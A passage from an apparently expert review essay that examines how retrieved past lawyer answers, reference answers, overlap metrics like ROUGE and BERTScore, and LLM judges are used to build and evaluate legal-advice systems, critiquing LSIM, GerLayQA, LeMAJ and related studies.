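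But LSIM's reply also told her that the prosecutor might be willing to dismiss the charges, "especially considering your boyfriend's criminal history". That is backwards, since a criminal record normally makes a prosecutor less willing to dismiss charges. Llama 2, without any past answers, correctly said that the boyfriend's history made it likely that the prosecutor would continue. LSIM's reply then said that his record might not influence the decision, and advised her on what to do if she did "decide to drop the charges". Yao and colleagues discuss only the sentence that agrees with the lawyer. They don't print the past questions that LSIM found for her, so readers can't see whether the correction or the mistake came from a past answer.

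In the third example, a detective interviewing a 12-year-old took the parent's phone out of the room for 5 to 15 minutes, and the parent asked whether the police had the right to do that. The lawyer answered in one sentence that the phone must be returned undamaged and that the parent could always end the interview. Yao and colleagues count LSIM's reply as better because it also said that the parent had a right to get the phone back, but the parent apparently already had it back. Neither sentence answers the parent's question, so agreement with the lawyer is a doubtful measure of quality here.

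Both of the model's replies in this example contain errors. According to the reply from Llama 2 alone, officers can generally search a phone during an investigation if they have "reasonable suspicion". But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that they generally need a warrant, even after arresting the phone's owner. LSIM's reply didn't contain that mistake, and it included the point that taking the phone might be an unreasonable seizure. However, it also included the claim that police in most jurisdictions need consent from a parent, guardian or lawyer before questioning a minor, which isn't the rule in most US states. A parent who believed this might expect a court to throw out the interview.

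LSIM's replies were shorter than the unassisted ones in all three examples, very slightly in the first and by about a third in the last. They were still much longer than the lawyers' replies, with more than ten times as many words in the phone example. Llama 2 therefore copied little, if any, of the lawyers' brevity.

### What else could explain the gain

If past answers work mainly by showing the model how a lawyer writes, then three answers picked at random from the answer bank should help nearly as much as three close matches. Yao and colleagues didn't try this. Their results do contain a hint, though. A search with text-embedding-3-large should usually find better matches than BM25, which depends on shared words. With GPT-4o, the two differ by only 0.28 points on METEOR. With Llama 2, they also differ by 0.28. If the quality of the match mattered a great deal, one would expect a larger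 difference. (It's also possible that both searches usually find something adequate in a bank of nearly 13,000 questions about one area of law.)

This makes LSIM's lead harder to interpret. Ten searches give nearly the same result, and LSIM does much better than all of them. Perhaps matching by legal topic finds a different and more useful kind of past question. But LSIM also adds the fact-rule chain to the prompt. A label like "appeal" might lead the model to discuss an appeal even if none of the past answers mentioned one. The labels could also raise the automatic scores just by adding words that lawyers use to the prompt.

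The ordinary searches may also have supplied fewer past answers than LSIM, which supplies three. Yao and colleagues describe those searches as finding "the closest match", in the singular. If they supplied only one, part of LSIM's lead could come from having more examples.

Yao and colleagues did run an ablation, a test in which researchers remove parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They ran it with Llama 3 and removed one half of LSIM at a time:

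| Version | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSIM | 21.00 | 14.74 | 83.23 |
| LSIM without the fact-rule chain | 19.10 | 12.88 | 82.45 |
| LSIM without the meaning of the question's text | 18.77 | 12.62 | 82.48 |
| Ordinary search (text-embedding-3-large) | 18.62 | 12.53 | 82.52 |

Each half alone does about as well as an ordinary search, and nearly all of LSIM's lead appears only when both are present. This is some evidence against the number of examples as the main explanation. If the version without the chain still supplied three past answers, it had as many as full LSIM and yet scored only 0.48 points above the ordinary search on METEOR. (Its own search may have been weaker, which would hide some of the benefit.)

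The ablation doesn't show how the chain helps, because LSIM uses it in both the search and the prompt. The researchers describe the first cut-down version only as LSIM "without the Logical Structure module", so they probably removed the chain from both. The other version presumably kept the labels in the prompt but did no better than ordinary search, so the labels alone don't seem to be enough. However, that version also had to search without the text of the question, and a search for only "evidence, possession" would return many poor matches.

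Testing the search and the prompt separately would have settled this. The next table shows Llama 3's METEOR scores for the combinations Yao and colleagues report. It leaves out the ablation because it's unclear where its versions belong.

| Past answers in the prompt | Without the chain in the prompt | With the chain in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.13 | Not reported |
| Three chosen at random | Not reported | Not reported |
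| Closest by ordinary search | 18.62 | Not reported |
| Three chosen by LSIM | Not reported | 21.00 |

The two most useful tests to add would be random answers without the chain and LSIM's three answers without the chain. If random answers scored about 18.6, the gain from ordinary retrieval would have little to do with finding a similar question. If LSIM's answers still scored close to 21 without the chain, its gain would be due to its search. Filling all five gaps would take only 3,240 short replies per run. Other researchers could do this with the code and data that Yao and colleagues released, ideally using a current model and the same number of past answers in every prompt.

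Yao and colleagues list two limitations, a possible shortage of relevant cases and the lack of interaction with users, and neither concerns how they tested LSIM. They say letting users reply to follow-up questions would require a redesign, and they plan to extend the method to healthcare and finance.

### Later work

Yao and colleagues presented LSIM in April 2025 at NAACL, a major conference on language processing. No independent replication seems to have appeared since. The same team compared its Intelligent Legal Assistant, which asks users for missing facts, with GPT-4o and two commercial products, AI Lawyer and Callidus AI, but not with LSIM, so that comparison doesn't check LSIM's results.

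In *From Query to Counsel*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize LSIM as a system that retrieves by similarity of meaning. They say such systems often confuse terms that sound alike but differ in law. For example, a system might confuse "burglary" with "robbery". The concern is reasonable, but they overlook the fact-rule chain. They also didn't run LSIM, so they offer no evidence about how often it makes this mistake.

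Their own system, JurisMA, answers Chinese legal questions without using past answers. An LLM turns the question into a graph of the people, events, claims and legal issues involved, and this graph goes into the prompt. Other LLM agents then draft a reply, check its wording and look up statutes. JurisMA is relevant to LSIM because it tests whether a structured description of the question can help without past answers. At first sight, the graph helps a lot. On a set of consultation questions whose reference answers the researchers had corrected, JurisMA scored 31.14 on ROUGE-L with the graph and 21.57 without it.

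That drop probably overstates the graph's contribution. Qwen2.5-14B, the model Lu and colleagues used to build JurisMA, scored 23.70 with none of the added parts. JurisMA without its graph therefore did worse than the plain model, as did the versions without the coordinating agent (21.30) or the revision stage (19.96). If each part helped on its own, a system missing one should still beat a model with none. The cut-down versions may have differed from the full system in some other way, such as lacking its extra training. That training, on lawyer-approved answers and deliberately flawed ones, raised the plain model's ROUGE-L by 5.56 points by itself. The full system leads the plain model by 7.44 points, so most of that lead may come from the training rather than the graph.

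GLEAR, the Chinese system that connects past questions to cases and statutes, comes closer to repeating LSIM's main comparison. Sun and colleagues had four models answer with no retrieval, with ordinary retrieval, and with GLEAR. Human experts and an LLM, DeepSeek-R1, then scored replies to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The experts and DeepSeek-R1 both gave all four models higher accuracy scores with ordinary retrieval than with none, and the highest with GLEAR. Ordinary retrieval accounted for 18% to 44% of the total gain in accuracy, similar to its share of LSIM's gain on the automatic scores.

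Two teams have therefore found that a search using legal structure beats an ordinary one, in different countries and with different scoring methods. This makes it less likely that LSIM's lead comes only from the use of ROUGE or from Justia's short replies. But it is little evidence about past answers, because the ordinary retrieval in Sun and colleagues' test returned passages from court cases and statutes, and GLEAR's prompts also contain cases and statutory articles. The models had only 6 to 8 billion parameters and may have needed the legal text more than a current model would. Sun and colleagues also did not include a control with random material.

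## How far a lawyer's forum answer can serve as the correct answer

Yao and colleagues treated one lawyer's post on Justia as the correct answer to each question, so a reply that repeated the lawyer's mistake gained points. Büttner and Habernal (2024), in *Answering legal questions from laymen in German civil law system*, also treated lawyers' answers as correct, but they measured how high and how low the scores can realistically go. Their figures suggest that the scores can show whether a reply is on topic and worded a bit like the lawyer's, but the scores are a very poor guide to whether the reply is legally right.

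### A paid forum with satisfied customers

Büttner and Habernal's dataset, GerLayQA, comes from a German website where people offer lawyers a fee to answer a question, whereas lawyers on Justia answer for free. Prices were visible for only a small part of the data, where they ranged from €25 to €400 and averaged €64. At German lawyers' average hourly rates (€142 to €252), €64 pays for 15 to 27 minutes of work.

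In one example, a buyer wanted to cancel an order for a new car. The terms confirmed every order without a delivery date. The lawyer replied that this term was invalid under section 308 of the German Civil Code, and that the buyer should set the seller a two-week deadline under section 323 and could withdraw once it had passed. The lawyer ended by warning that the answer relied on the buyer's account and that even slight differences in the facts could change the result.

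The researchers collected more than 180,000 entries, posted between 2004 and 2023, and kept those that met four conditions:

- The lawyer's answer cites at least one section of a statute.
- The person who asked gave it three or more stars out of five.
- The question is no longer than 500 tokens.
- The answer doesn't refer to law that has since changed.

This left 43,612 pairs of questions and answers. GerLayQA consists of the 21,538 pairs that are based on the Civil Code, which governs most private disputes, such as those over contracts, rent and inheritance.

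None of these conditions tests whether the answer is right. The stars measure a layperson's satisfaction, as the user ratings of Intelligent Legal Assistant did. The average rating was 4.7 stars, so excluding everything below three removed only about 100 pairs.

The citation requirement is more useful because a reader can look up the section, but it tests only the form of an answer. The filter for consultation questions in *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test set for legal AI agents, does this even more explicitly. It favors answers with a direct reply and a legal basis, and its instructions forbid the reviewer from judging whether the cited law is accurate.

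Askari, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Answer Retrieval in Legal Community Question Answering*, could also use other lawyers' agreement, a better signal. They collected 9,846 bankruptcy questions and 33,670 answers by lawyers from the US site Avvo, where lawyers can mark that they agree with another lawyer's answer. An answer counted as the best if at least three lawyers had agreed with it or if the asker had picked it as the most helpful, so the label still partly reflects the asker's satisfaction.

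### How little room the scores leave for a legal error

Büttner and Habernal had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answer each test question twice, once from the question alone and once with the statute sections the lawyer had cited. As a low reference point, they scored the bare text of those sections, as if the user had simply looked up the law. As a high reference point, they had GPT-3.5 reword the lawyer's answer while keeping all the information, and scored the result. Scores run from 0 to 1.

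| Text compared with the lawyer's answer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statute text | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5, question only | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 with the cited statutes | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| The lawyer's answer, reworded | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The usable range of BERTScore is therefore about 0.13, not 1. Statute text, which contains no advice about anyone's situation, scores nearly as high as GPT-3.5. Even with the right statutes, GPT-3.5 gets only 28% of the way from the bottom of this range to the top, and 18% of the way on ROUGE-L. (Yao and colleagues published no such floor or ceiling for LSIM, so it's hard to say what its gain of one to two BERTScore points out of 100 is worth.)

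Legal errors often don't show up in these margins. Suppose the lawyer wrote "you can withdraw from the contract after the deadline". If a model writes "cannot" instead of "can", it gives the opposite advice but still scores 0.89 on ROUGE-L, because eight of the nine words match in order. A correct paraphrase, "once the two weeks are over you may cancel the purchase", scores only 0.20. BERTScore handles paraphrases better, but it may also miss the error, because "can" and "cannot" occur in similar sentences and so tend to have similar embeddings.

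Averaging makes reversed advice even harder to detect from ROUGE-L scores. If the lawyer's answer and the model's have 100 words each, turning one matching word into its opposite lowers ROUGE-L by 0.01. If a model did this in one answer out of ten, its average would fall by 0.001. By comparison, adding the statutes to GPT-3.5's prompt raised the average by 0.017. A model could therefore mislead a tenth of its users on the main point and still score higher than a model that misled none, if its wording was slightly closer to the lawyers'.

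The top of the scale is also less realistic than it looks. Büttner and Habernal treat the reworded text as what another lawyer would write when giving the same advice. But a rewording mostly keeps the original's order and choice of points, and a second lawyer who started from the question would probably choose both differently. Two good lawyers' answers might score well below 0.37 when compared with each other, perhaps not far above GPT-3.5's. Comparing lawyers' answers in the Avvo data could settle this, because each question there has 3.4 of them on average.

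Neither score measures whether the statutes made the advice more accurate, so these numbers don't seem to support Büttner and Habernal's suggestion that finding the relevant law may not be essential for people who want initial advice. They suggest this because the statutes improved the scores only slightly, but on BERTScore the statutes doubled GPT-3.5's lead over bare statute text.

Their test of statute search has a similar problem. The top ten results from the best search method included only 23% of the sections the lawyers had cited. But many of the other sections it returned looked relevant to the researchers, and counted as mistakes only because the lawyer hadn't cited them.

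Some evidence supports scoring answers by word overlap. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores for 45 solutions to German law exam problems with grades from human reviewers who didn't know who or what had written them. METEOR, a word-overlap score, correlated with the average human grade at about 0.72, which is quite strong. But German exam solutions follow a fixed pattern (state the rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts, conclude), and the reference solutions cover the whole problem, while a forum answer does neither.

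*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when reference answers are less uniform, a model can match their wording more closely than another model does and still be correct less often. The paper used 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency, with the agency's official replies as references. Given the relevant law, the small model Qwen3-8B had a ROUGE-L of 39.0, against 26.5 for GPT-4o. But only 18% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct according to an LLM grader, against 59% of GPT-4o's. The grader was GPT-4o itself and might have favored its own answers, but people who checked those answers accepted even more of them.

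### What the researchers noticed when they read the answers

Büttner and Habernal also read some of GPT-3.5's answers alongside the lawyers'. GPT-3.5 mostly restated the statute in simpler words, often without telling the user what to do. The lawyers were more direct and suggested next steps, but they quoted more legal text, which made their answers harder to follow.

One customer had agreed to pay €4,300 for a bed and then found what looked like the same bed for €1,895. The lawyer thought a challenge under section 138, which voids immoral transactions, was "certainly well feasible". GPT-3.5 wrote that the transaction might be immoral and recommended seeing a lawyer.

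The more important difference concerned missing facts. The owner of a small solar installation asked whether the installer had to hand over the login for an official register. Under section 273, the installer may withhold it if the owner owes something under the same contract, such as an unpaid bill. The owner hadn't said whether there was any such debt, and the lawyer wrote that they couldn't judge whether the installer had this right. GPT-3.5 answered that the installer could not refuse, because the owner had no apparent claim against the installer.

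The lawyer's answer gets the claim the wrong way around, at least in the published English translation. The issue is whether the installer has a claim against the owner. Büttner and Habernal print the answer to illustrate missing facts and don't comment on the reversal. The answer contains all the right terms ("due claim", "right of retention"), so it would score well on a measure based on overlap.

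The researchers found that the model's answers often matched the lawyers' in essence, but they stress that they lack the legal training to verify this. They recommend that lawyers take part in future evaluations. *TruQALIA*, a German research project that started in 2025 and is funded by the DFG, the country's main research funder, still lists the lack of thorough evaluation of generated legal answers as a gap.

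### Why one lawyer's answer is an uncertain standard

A short reference answer can make a fuller one look wrong. Chae and colleagues found that 10.8% of GPT-4o's answers were acceptable to people but rejected by the LLM grader, mostly where the agency's official reply was brief and the model had added details. People accepted 72% of the answers, so the grader rejected about 15% of those. It accepted an answer that people rejected in only 0.9% of cases. Rejection of good answers is probably a bigger problem with Justia's very short replies.

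Büttner and Habernal found that some questions, even after filtering, didn't contain enough information for anyone to answer them properly. In one, a father had received a letter from a lawyer accusing him of defamation. The lawyer who answered assumed that the letter was sent on behalf of the father's former partner, but noted that this was unclear and that the answer depended on it. A model that assumed otherwise, or asked the father on whose behalf it was sent, would lose points for differing from the reference answer.

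Lawyers also disagree with one another, which a single reference answer doesn't show. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had applied particular articles without citing them. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 cases. In Nagl and colleagues' study, three reviewers graded each exam solution, and the highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts who compared long answers to legal questions agreed only moderately on which was better.

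These studies measured labels, grades and preferences, so they don't show how often two lawyers would give the same client different advice. But some disagreement seems unavoidable. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that lawyers can apply the same law to the same issue and reach opposite conclusions, with no "perfect answer". Büttner and Habernal suggest having a second lawyer check each reference answer. That would catch plain mistakes, but when both lawyers' views are defensible, it would be better to keep both answers.

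Lawyers may also write with future business in mind. The lawyer in the bed case offered to write to the seller for the customer and ask for the money back. This offer is useful to the customer, but a model can't do the same and shouldn't lose points for not offering. One example doesn't show how common such offers are. The lawyers in GerLayQA hedged less than GPT-3.5, even though they were answering in public.

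Finally, a correct answer can become wrong. South Korea split its fire safety code into two new codes in 2022. Chae and colleagues report that search engines still often rank the old pages highest, and that models trained on older text often repeat the obsolete standards. GerLayQA's filter removes answers that cite changed statutes, but it can't catch answers that are outdated because courts began to read an unchanged statute differently.

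### Grading an answer point by point

Human grading can still depend on a reference answer. In *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), law graduate students rated answers for correctness, which the instructions defined partly as how closely an answer matched the "true answer".

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, developed a method that can work without a reference answer. The researchers, from the legal software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, asked four lawyers how they review someone else's work. The lawyers said that they check an answer one statement at a time against the contract, then look for anything missing. LeMAJ has an LLM do the same. It splits an answer into separate points, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. Three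 scores follow from the counts:

correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
recall = correct / (correct + missing)

In one example, an answer about the payment terms in a contract made two correct points and one irrelevant one, and failed to mention that the supplier could suspend its services if the customer paid late. Its correctness is 2/2 = 1, and its precision and recall are both 2/3. A reader can see which points lowered the scores, which is impossible with a BERTScore of 0.66.

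The researchers compared these scores with lawyers' ratings of correctness, on the company's own contracts and on a set of public ones:

| Method | Correlation, company's contracts | Correlation, public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The 0.70 is impressive but probably too high. The model that wrote the answers made so few mistakes that the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand, out of 170, and deliberate errors may be easier to find than natural ones. On the company's contracts, LeMAJ's correlation was low, though still higher than the older scores' correlations. More than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, so a few disagreements could change that correlation a lot.

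Automatic labeling can also miss rare errors. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained a smaller model to do the labeling. One version reached 82% accuracy but labeled no points as incorrect, although lawyers had labeled 24 of 2,144 that way. Incorrect points matter most to someone deciding whether to act on legal advice.

Splitting answers into points also helped two legal experts agree on correctness. They gave the same rating to 77% of answers on an ordinary five-point scale, and to 88% when they rated LeMAJ's points. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed (53% and 54%), which makes sense because lawyers can check a fact against a contract but have to decide for themselves what a client needs to know.

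LeMAJ can work without a reference answer because it can check answers against the contract, which contains the information needed for a question about, say, payment terms. When a woman asks whether she can drop charges against her boyfriend, there is no such document, so someone must first choose the statutes and cases to check the answer against. A lawyer's forum reply could still provide a partial list of points that a good answer should include, but points missing from that list are not necessarily wrong.

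### Checking single claims against the law

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) illustrates that mistake. Its dataset, ClaimRAG-LAW, has 317 questions and reference answers about the EU's data protection regulation, in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them. A program splits each answer from the system being tested into claims and checks every claim against both the reference answer and the retrieved law.

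For the system that they consider the best, GPT-4o with an embedding search, the claims divide as follows:

| Claims in the generated answers | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the reference answer | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Supported only by the retrieved law | 37.2% | 27.1% |
| Supported by neither | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The benchmark counts the claims in the second row as incorrect. Some may be irrelevant or describe a rule that doesn't apply to the question, but others are probably accurate additions that the reference answer leaves out. Precision, which Das and colleagues consider especially important in law, is the first row, so it still depends entirely on the reference answer.

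The program also has trouble recognizing contradictions. The legal expert found seven claims in the English data that contradicted the law. The program found one of them and wrongly flagged about 37 other claims. In the French data, it found 8 of 24. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 4.4% in English and 28.1% in French. The sample is small, and the program used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might do much better. The program was much better at splitting answers into claims, with at least 98% accuracy in both languages.

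Reference answers written by a model are not obviously more reliable than a lawyer's, either. For *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a lawyer reviewed a sample of machine-generated questions on Portuguese law and found that 12.1% had a wrong reference answer.

### LLM judges compared with experts

The most common alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Studies often justify using one by reporting how often it agrees with people, which can be misleading. In *LEGAL-UQA* (2024), a test of constitutional questions in Urdu and English, an automatic judge matched 89% of 1,116 human grades. But 96% of the human grades were positive, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed more often and caught no errors.

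Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With p = 0.892 and c = 0.837, κ = 0.055 / 0.163 = 0.34, which is low. The judge failed 37 of the 49 bad answers, but it also failed 109 good ones.

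LLM judges do better when they work through a detailed list of criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote the criteria for each question, and two of the three LLM judges agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, close to the 0.59 between two experts. Nagl and colleagues found a kappa of 0.60 between their judge and human reviewers on whether an exam solution should pass, and a correlation of 0.76 between the grades.

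There is a catch in Nagl and colleagues' results, though. The correlation was 0.76 for solutions written by people, including some with AI help, and 0.64 for those written by AI, which are the ones an LLM judge usually has to grade. They also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. On the human-written solutions it did at least as well as three of the five reviewers, and on the AI-written ones it didn't match any of them. (With only 45 solutions, these results are rough.)

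Other studies are less encouraging. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a judge of generated appeal rulings agreed with four legal experts at a kappa of only 0.45 on the predicted outcome. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' answers to a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o gave every model between 85 and 90 points, but the human examiners scored the weakest model 29 points below GPT-4.1 and noted many legal flaws that GPT-4o had missed.

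An LLM judge may still be good enough to compare models. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), an LLM judge and a lawyer graded answers to the same 50 questions. They agreed on which model was worst but not on which was best, though the difference between the lawyer's top two models was not statistically significant.

LLM judges do worst at representing minority views. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had three examiners and 26 LLMs grade 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On the ten answers where the official grading rules were clear, the examiners and LLMs gave similar grades. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Most of the LLMs graded as the majority did, and none reproduced the minority reading. Researchers who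 pick the LLM judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will therefore tend to get one that treats the majority view as the only correct one.

Most of these judges and the people they were compared with received a reference answer or an expert's list of criteria, which explains part of their agreement. Two of Chae and colleagues' researchers, who had no special legal expertise, reached a kappa of 0.88 on fire safety law because they had the official reply and the relevant law in front of them. If the reference answer is a mistaken forum post, a judge and a person can agree just as well and both be wrong. The automatic factuality grader in *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (2024) at least relies on answers that legal experts had vetted.

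*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark for German public law, relies less on the reference answer by instructing its judges to give credit for a different solution if it is legally sound. It also uses several models as judges, citing earlier work in which pooling three models improved agreement with human graders. Allowing different solutions is fairer to a good answer that differs from the lawyer's, but the judge then needs enough legal knowledge to recognize such an answer. The Polish exam suggests that GPT-4o was weakest at this. Newer models may be better, but researchers would need to check them against lawyers who research the question themselves instead of starting from the forum reply.

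## What past answers add to a prompt

If past answers mostly affect the manner of a reply and add little law, a short written instruction might work as well as an answer bank with thousands of entries. The tests so far suggest that examples often change the manner of a model's replies but supply law mainly when the search finds a close match. None of these tests separates the two effects for legal advice.

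### Storing the legal text with the answer

Case-based reasoning is an older branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. *CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) combines it with retrieval for an LLM. Each stored case has four parts: a question, a support text (the passage from a legal document that supports the answer), the entities named in that passage, and the answer. One stored question is how an Australian judgment clarified "reasonable grounds" for a search without a warrant. Its support text describes a search of someone who seemed nervous near a known drug-trafficking area. The answer is that police need specific facts pointing to a crime, and location and behavior aren't enough.

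To rank the stored cases, CBR-RAG adds up three cosine similarities:

score = 0.25 × sim(new question, past question) + 0.40 × sim(new question, support text) + 0.35 × sim(new question, entities)

For example, a stored case with similarities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 would score 0.225 + 0.280 + 0.210 = 0.715. One with similarities of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80 would score 0.188 + 0.320 + 0.280 = 0.788. The second case ranks higher, although its question is less similar, because three quarters of the weight is on the legal passage and the names in it. Wiratunga and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights.

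GPT-4 wrote all 2,084 cases in the researchers' collection from Australian legal documents. To make test questions, the researchers paired cases that mention the same statute and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write a question and answer that needed both. They kept 32 of the 35 question-answer pairs. Mistral-7B then answered the 32 questions with and without retrieved cases, and the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its answers and the reference answers. The average was 0.8967 without retrieval.

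| Cases in the prompt | Encoder | Support text only | Whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 0.8986 | 0.9068 |
| 1 | LegalBERT | 0.9020 | 0.9043 |
| 1 | AnglEBERT | 0.9121 | 0.9074 |
| 3 | BERT | 0.9007 | 0.8998 |
| 3 | LegalBERT | 0.9034 | 0.9045 |
| 3 | AnglEBERT | 0.9092 | 0.9141 |

The best result, 0.9141, came from three whole cases, and its lead over no retrieval is statistically significant. But with one case, the same encoder scored higher when the prompt contained only the support text. Averaged over the six rows, the support text raised the score by 0.0076, and the rest of the case, including the past answer, added another 0.0018. So about four fifths of the gain came with the legal text alone. Even the small remainder is doubtful, because the prompt for whole cases also included an instruction to answer "as a simple string (with no structure)", which the prompt for support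 text did not.

No lawyer wrote or graded any of these answers. Mistral-7B wrote the test questions and the reference answers, answered the questions, and supplied the embeddings for the scoring. It was given both source cases when it wrote each reference answer, so a successful search returned material it had already been given. The result shows that the search can find useful material and that the model's answer then moves closer to its own earlier one, but not that the advice became more correct. Wiratunga and colleagues suggest a review by a legal expert as the next step.

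### Examples compared with fine-tuning

*Interpretable Long-Form Legal Question Answering with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis, 2023) uses answers that legal professionals wrote. Its dataset, LLeQA, has 1,868 questions in French about Belgian law, from the website of a non-profit that explains the law to the public. The answers average 264 words.

Every prompt in their test included five statute articles that a search had found for the question. The researchers added no examples, one example, or as many as would fit. Each example was a similar past question with its articles and the expert's answer. They also fine-tuned each model on the dataset. The table shows METEOR scores for the models' answers, measured against the experts' answers.

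| Model | No examples | One example | Several examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.6 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 19.7 |
| WizardLM | 12.3 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 20.4 |
| TÜLU | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Guanaco | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 |
| Average | 9.5 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 18.2 |

One example helped three of the four models, and further examples added less on average. Fine-tuning helped all four the most. But a model can raise its METEOR score just by writing more. TÜLU tended to write short answers, and its score nearly tripled with several examples, but it may just have learned from them to write longer answers.

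The models also had to name the statute paragraphs that supported their answers, which is closer to a test of legal content. On a scale from 0 to 100, no model scored above 1.3 with or without examples, or above 3.5 after fine-tuning. The search was partly to blame, since its top five results contained on average less than half of the relevant articles. When Louis and colleagues read a sample of ten test questions' answers, they found fluent French from the two best models, with facts, dates, sources and conditions that seemed to be made up. Examples and fine-tuning had brought the wording closer to the experts' without making the answers reliable. (These were small models from 2023, with 7 billion parameters each.)

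### Examples that only fixed the format

Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *JBE-QA*. They split ten years of multiple-choice questions from the Japanese bar exam into 3,464 statements about the Constitution, the Civil Code and the Penal Code. They asked 26 models whether each statement was true, once with no examples and once with four. The same four examples appeared in every prompt, so they could rarely supply the relevant law.

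The models had to reply with only a 1 or a 0. Anything else counted as "false", whatever the model had concluded.

| Model | F1, no examples | F1, four examples | Usable replies, no examples | Usable replies, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.055 | 0.751 | 2.7% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.148 | 0.666 | 25.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.602 | 0.799 | 64.8% | 100% |
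| GPT-5 | 0.794 | 0.783 | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 0.769 | 0.762 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.678 | 0.620 | 100% | 99.9% |
| LLM-jp-3.1 (13B) | 0.582 | 0.244 | 100% | 20.2% |

Sonnet 4.5's F1 score rose sharply with four examples because they got it to stop adding explanations after its answers, not because they taught it much Japanese law. Eighteen of the 26 models had little trouble with format, giving a usable reply at least 98% of the time with and without the examples. Among those 18, the examples raised F1 for eight, lowered it for nine and left one unchanged. The average change was −0.003, so the four general examples taught these models essentially nothing about the law.

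LLM-jp had a different problem in that, after answering, it often went on to write about cash and extortion, the topic of the last example in the prompt. This kind of mistake could put another person's facts into a user's legal advice, and the user might not realize where they came from.

The true-or-false format is also easy to teach, and it tests only part of what a lawyer does. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), two Japanese models did best among the open models on single statements from JBE-QA. But even with retrieval, they scored 92 and 82 points on the multiple-choice section of the 2026 bar exam, below the pass mark of 99. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) got a model past the official passing score by training it on questions in the exam's original format and having it check its own answers. Training on questions split into separate statements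 didn't work as well.

### Sample answers and false citations

Choi and colleagues also checked for false citations in their Japanese essay test, in which sample answers mostly improved the format. A law graduate checked all 3,016 mentions of laws and precedents in the models' essays. The table shows how many were false.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
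|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

When the prompt included sample answers, Claude 3 Opus cited more than twice as many authorities, and the number of false ones rose from 21 to 53. The law faculty also gave its answers higher grades. The model apparently learned from the examples that legal essays cite authority, but the examples came from other years' exams and often didn't show which authority to cite. When the prompt also contained the relevant statutes, the model cited even more authorities and got far fewer wrong.

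The other two models behaved differently. GPT-4o's error rate barely changed, and o3 cited less with sample answers than without. Still, the risk seems real for an answer bank like the German GerLayQA, in which every answer cites a statute. A model given three such answers may cite statutes to match them, so it would be safer to include the text of the cited law in the prompt too.

### Whether the examples need to be right

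If examples only convey manner, their correctness shouldn't matter much. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* is the best-known evidence for this. It tested 12 models on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered results by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered results more, by 3 to 16 points. The researchers suggest that the models could do these tasks before they saw the examples.

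Louis and colleagues relied on this finding when they had GPT-3.5 mark which statute paragraphs supported each answer. Its markings matched the experts' poorly (an F1 of 47.5%), but the researchers considered them good enough to use in examples. By the same reasoning, the answers in an answer bank would be fairly harmless when wrong, but fairly useless as a source of law even when right.

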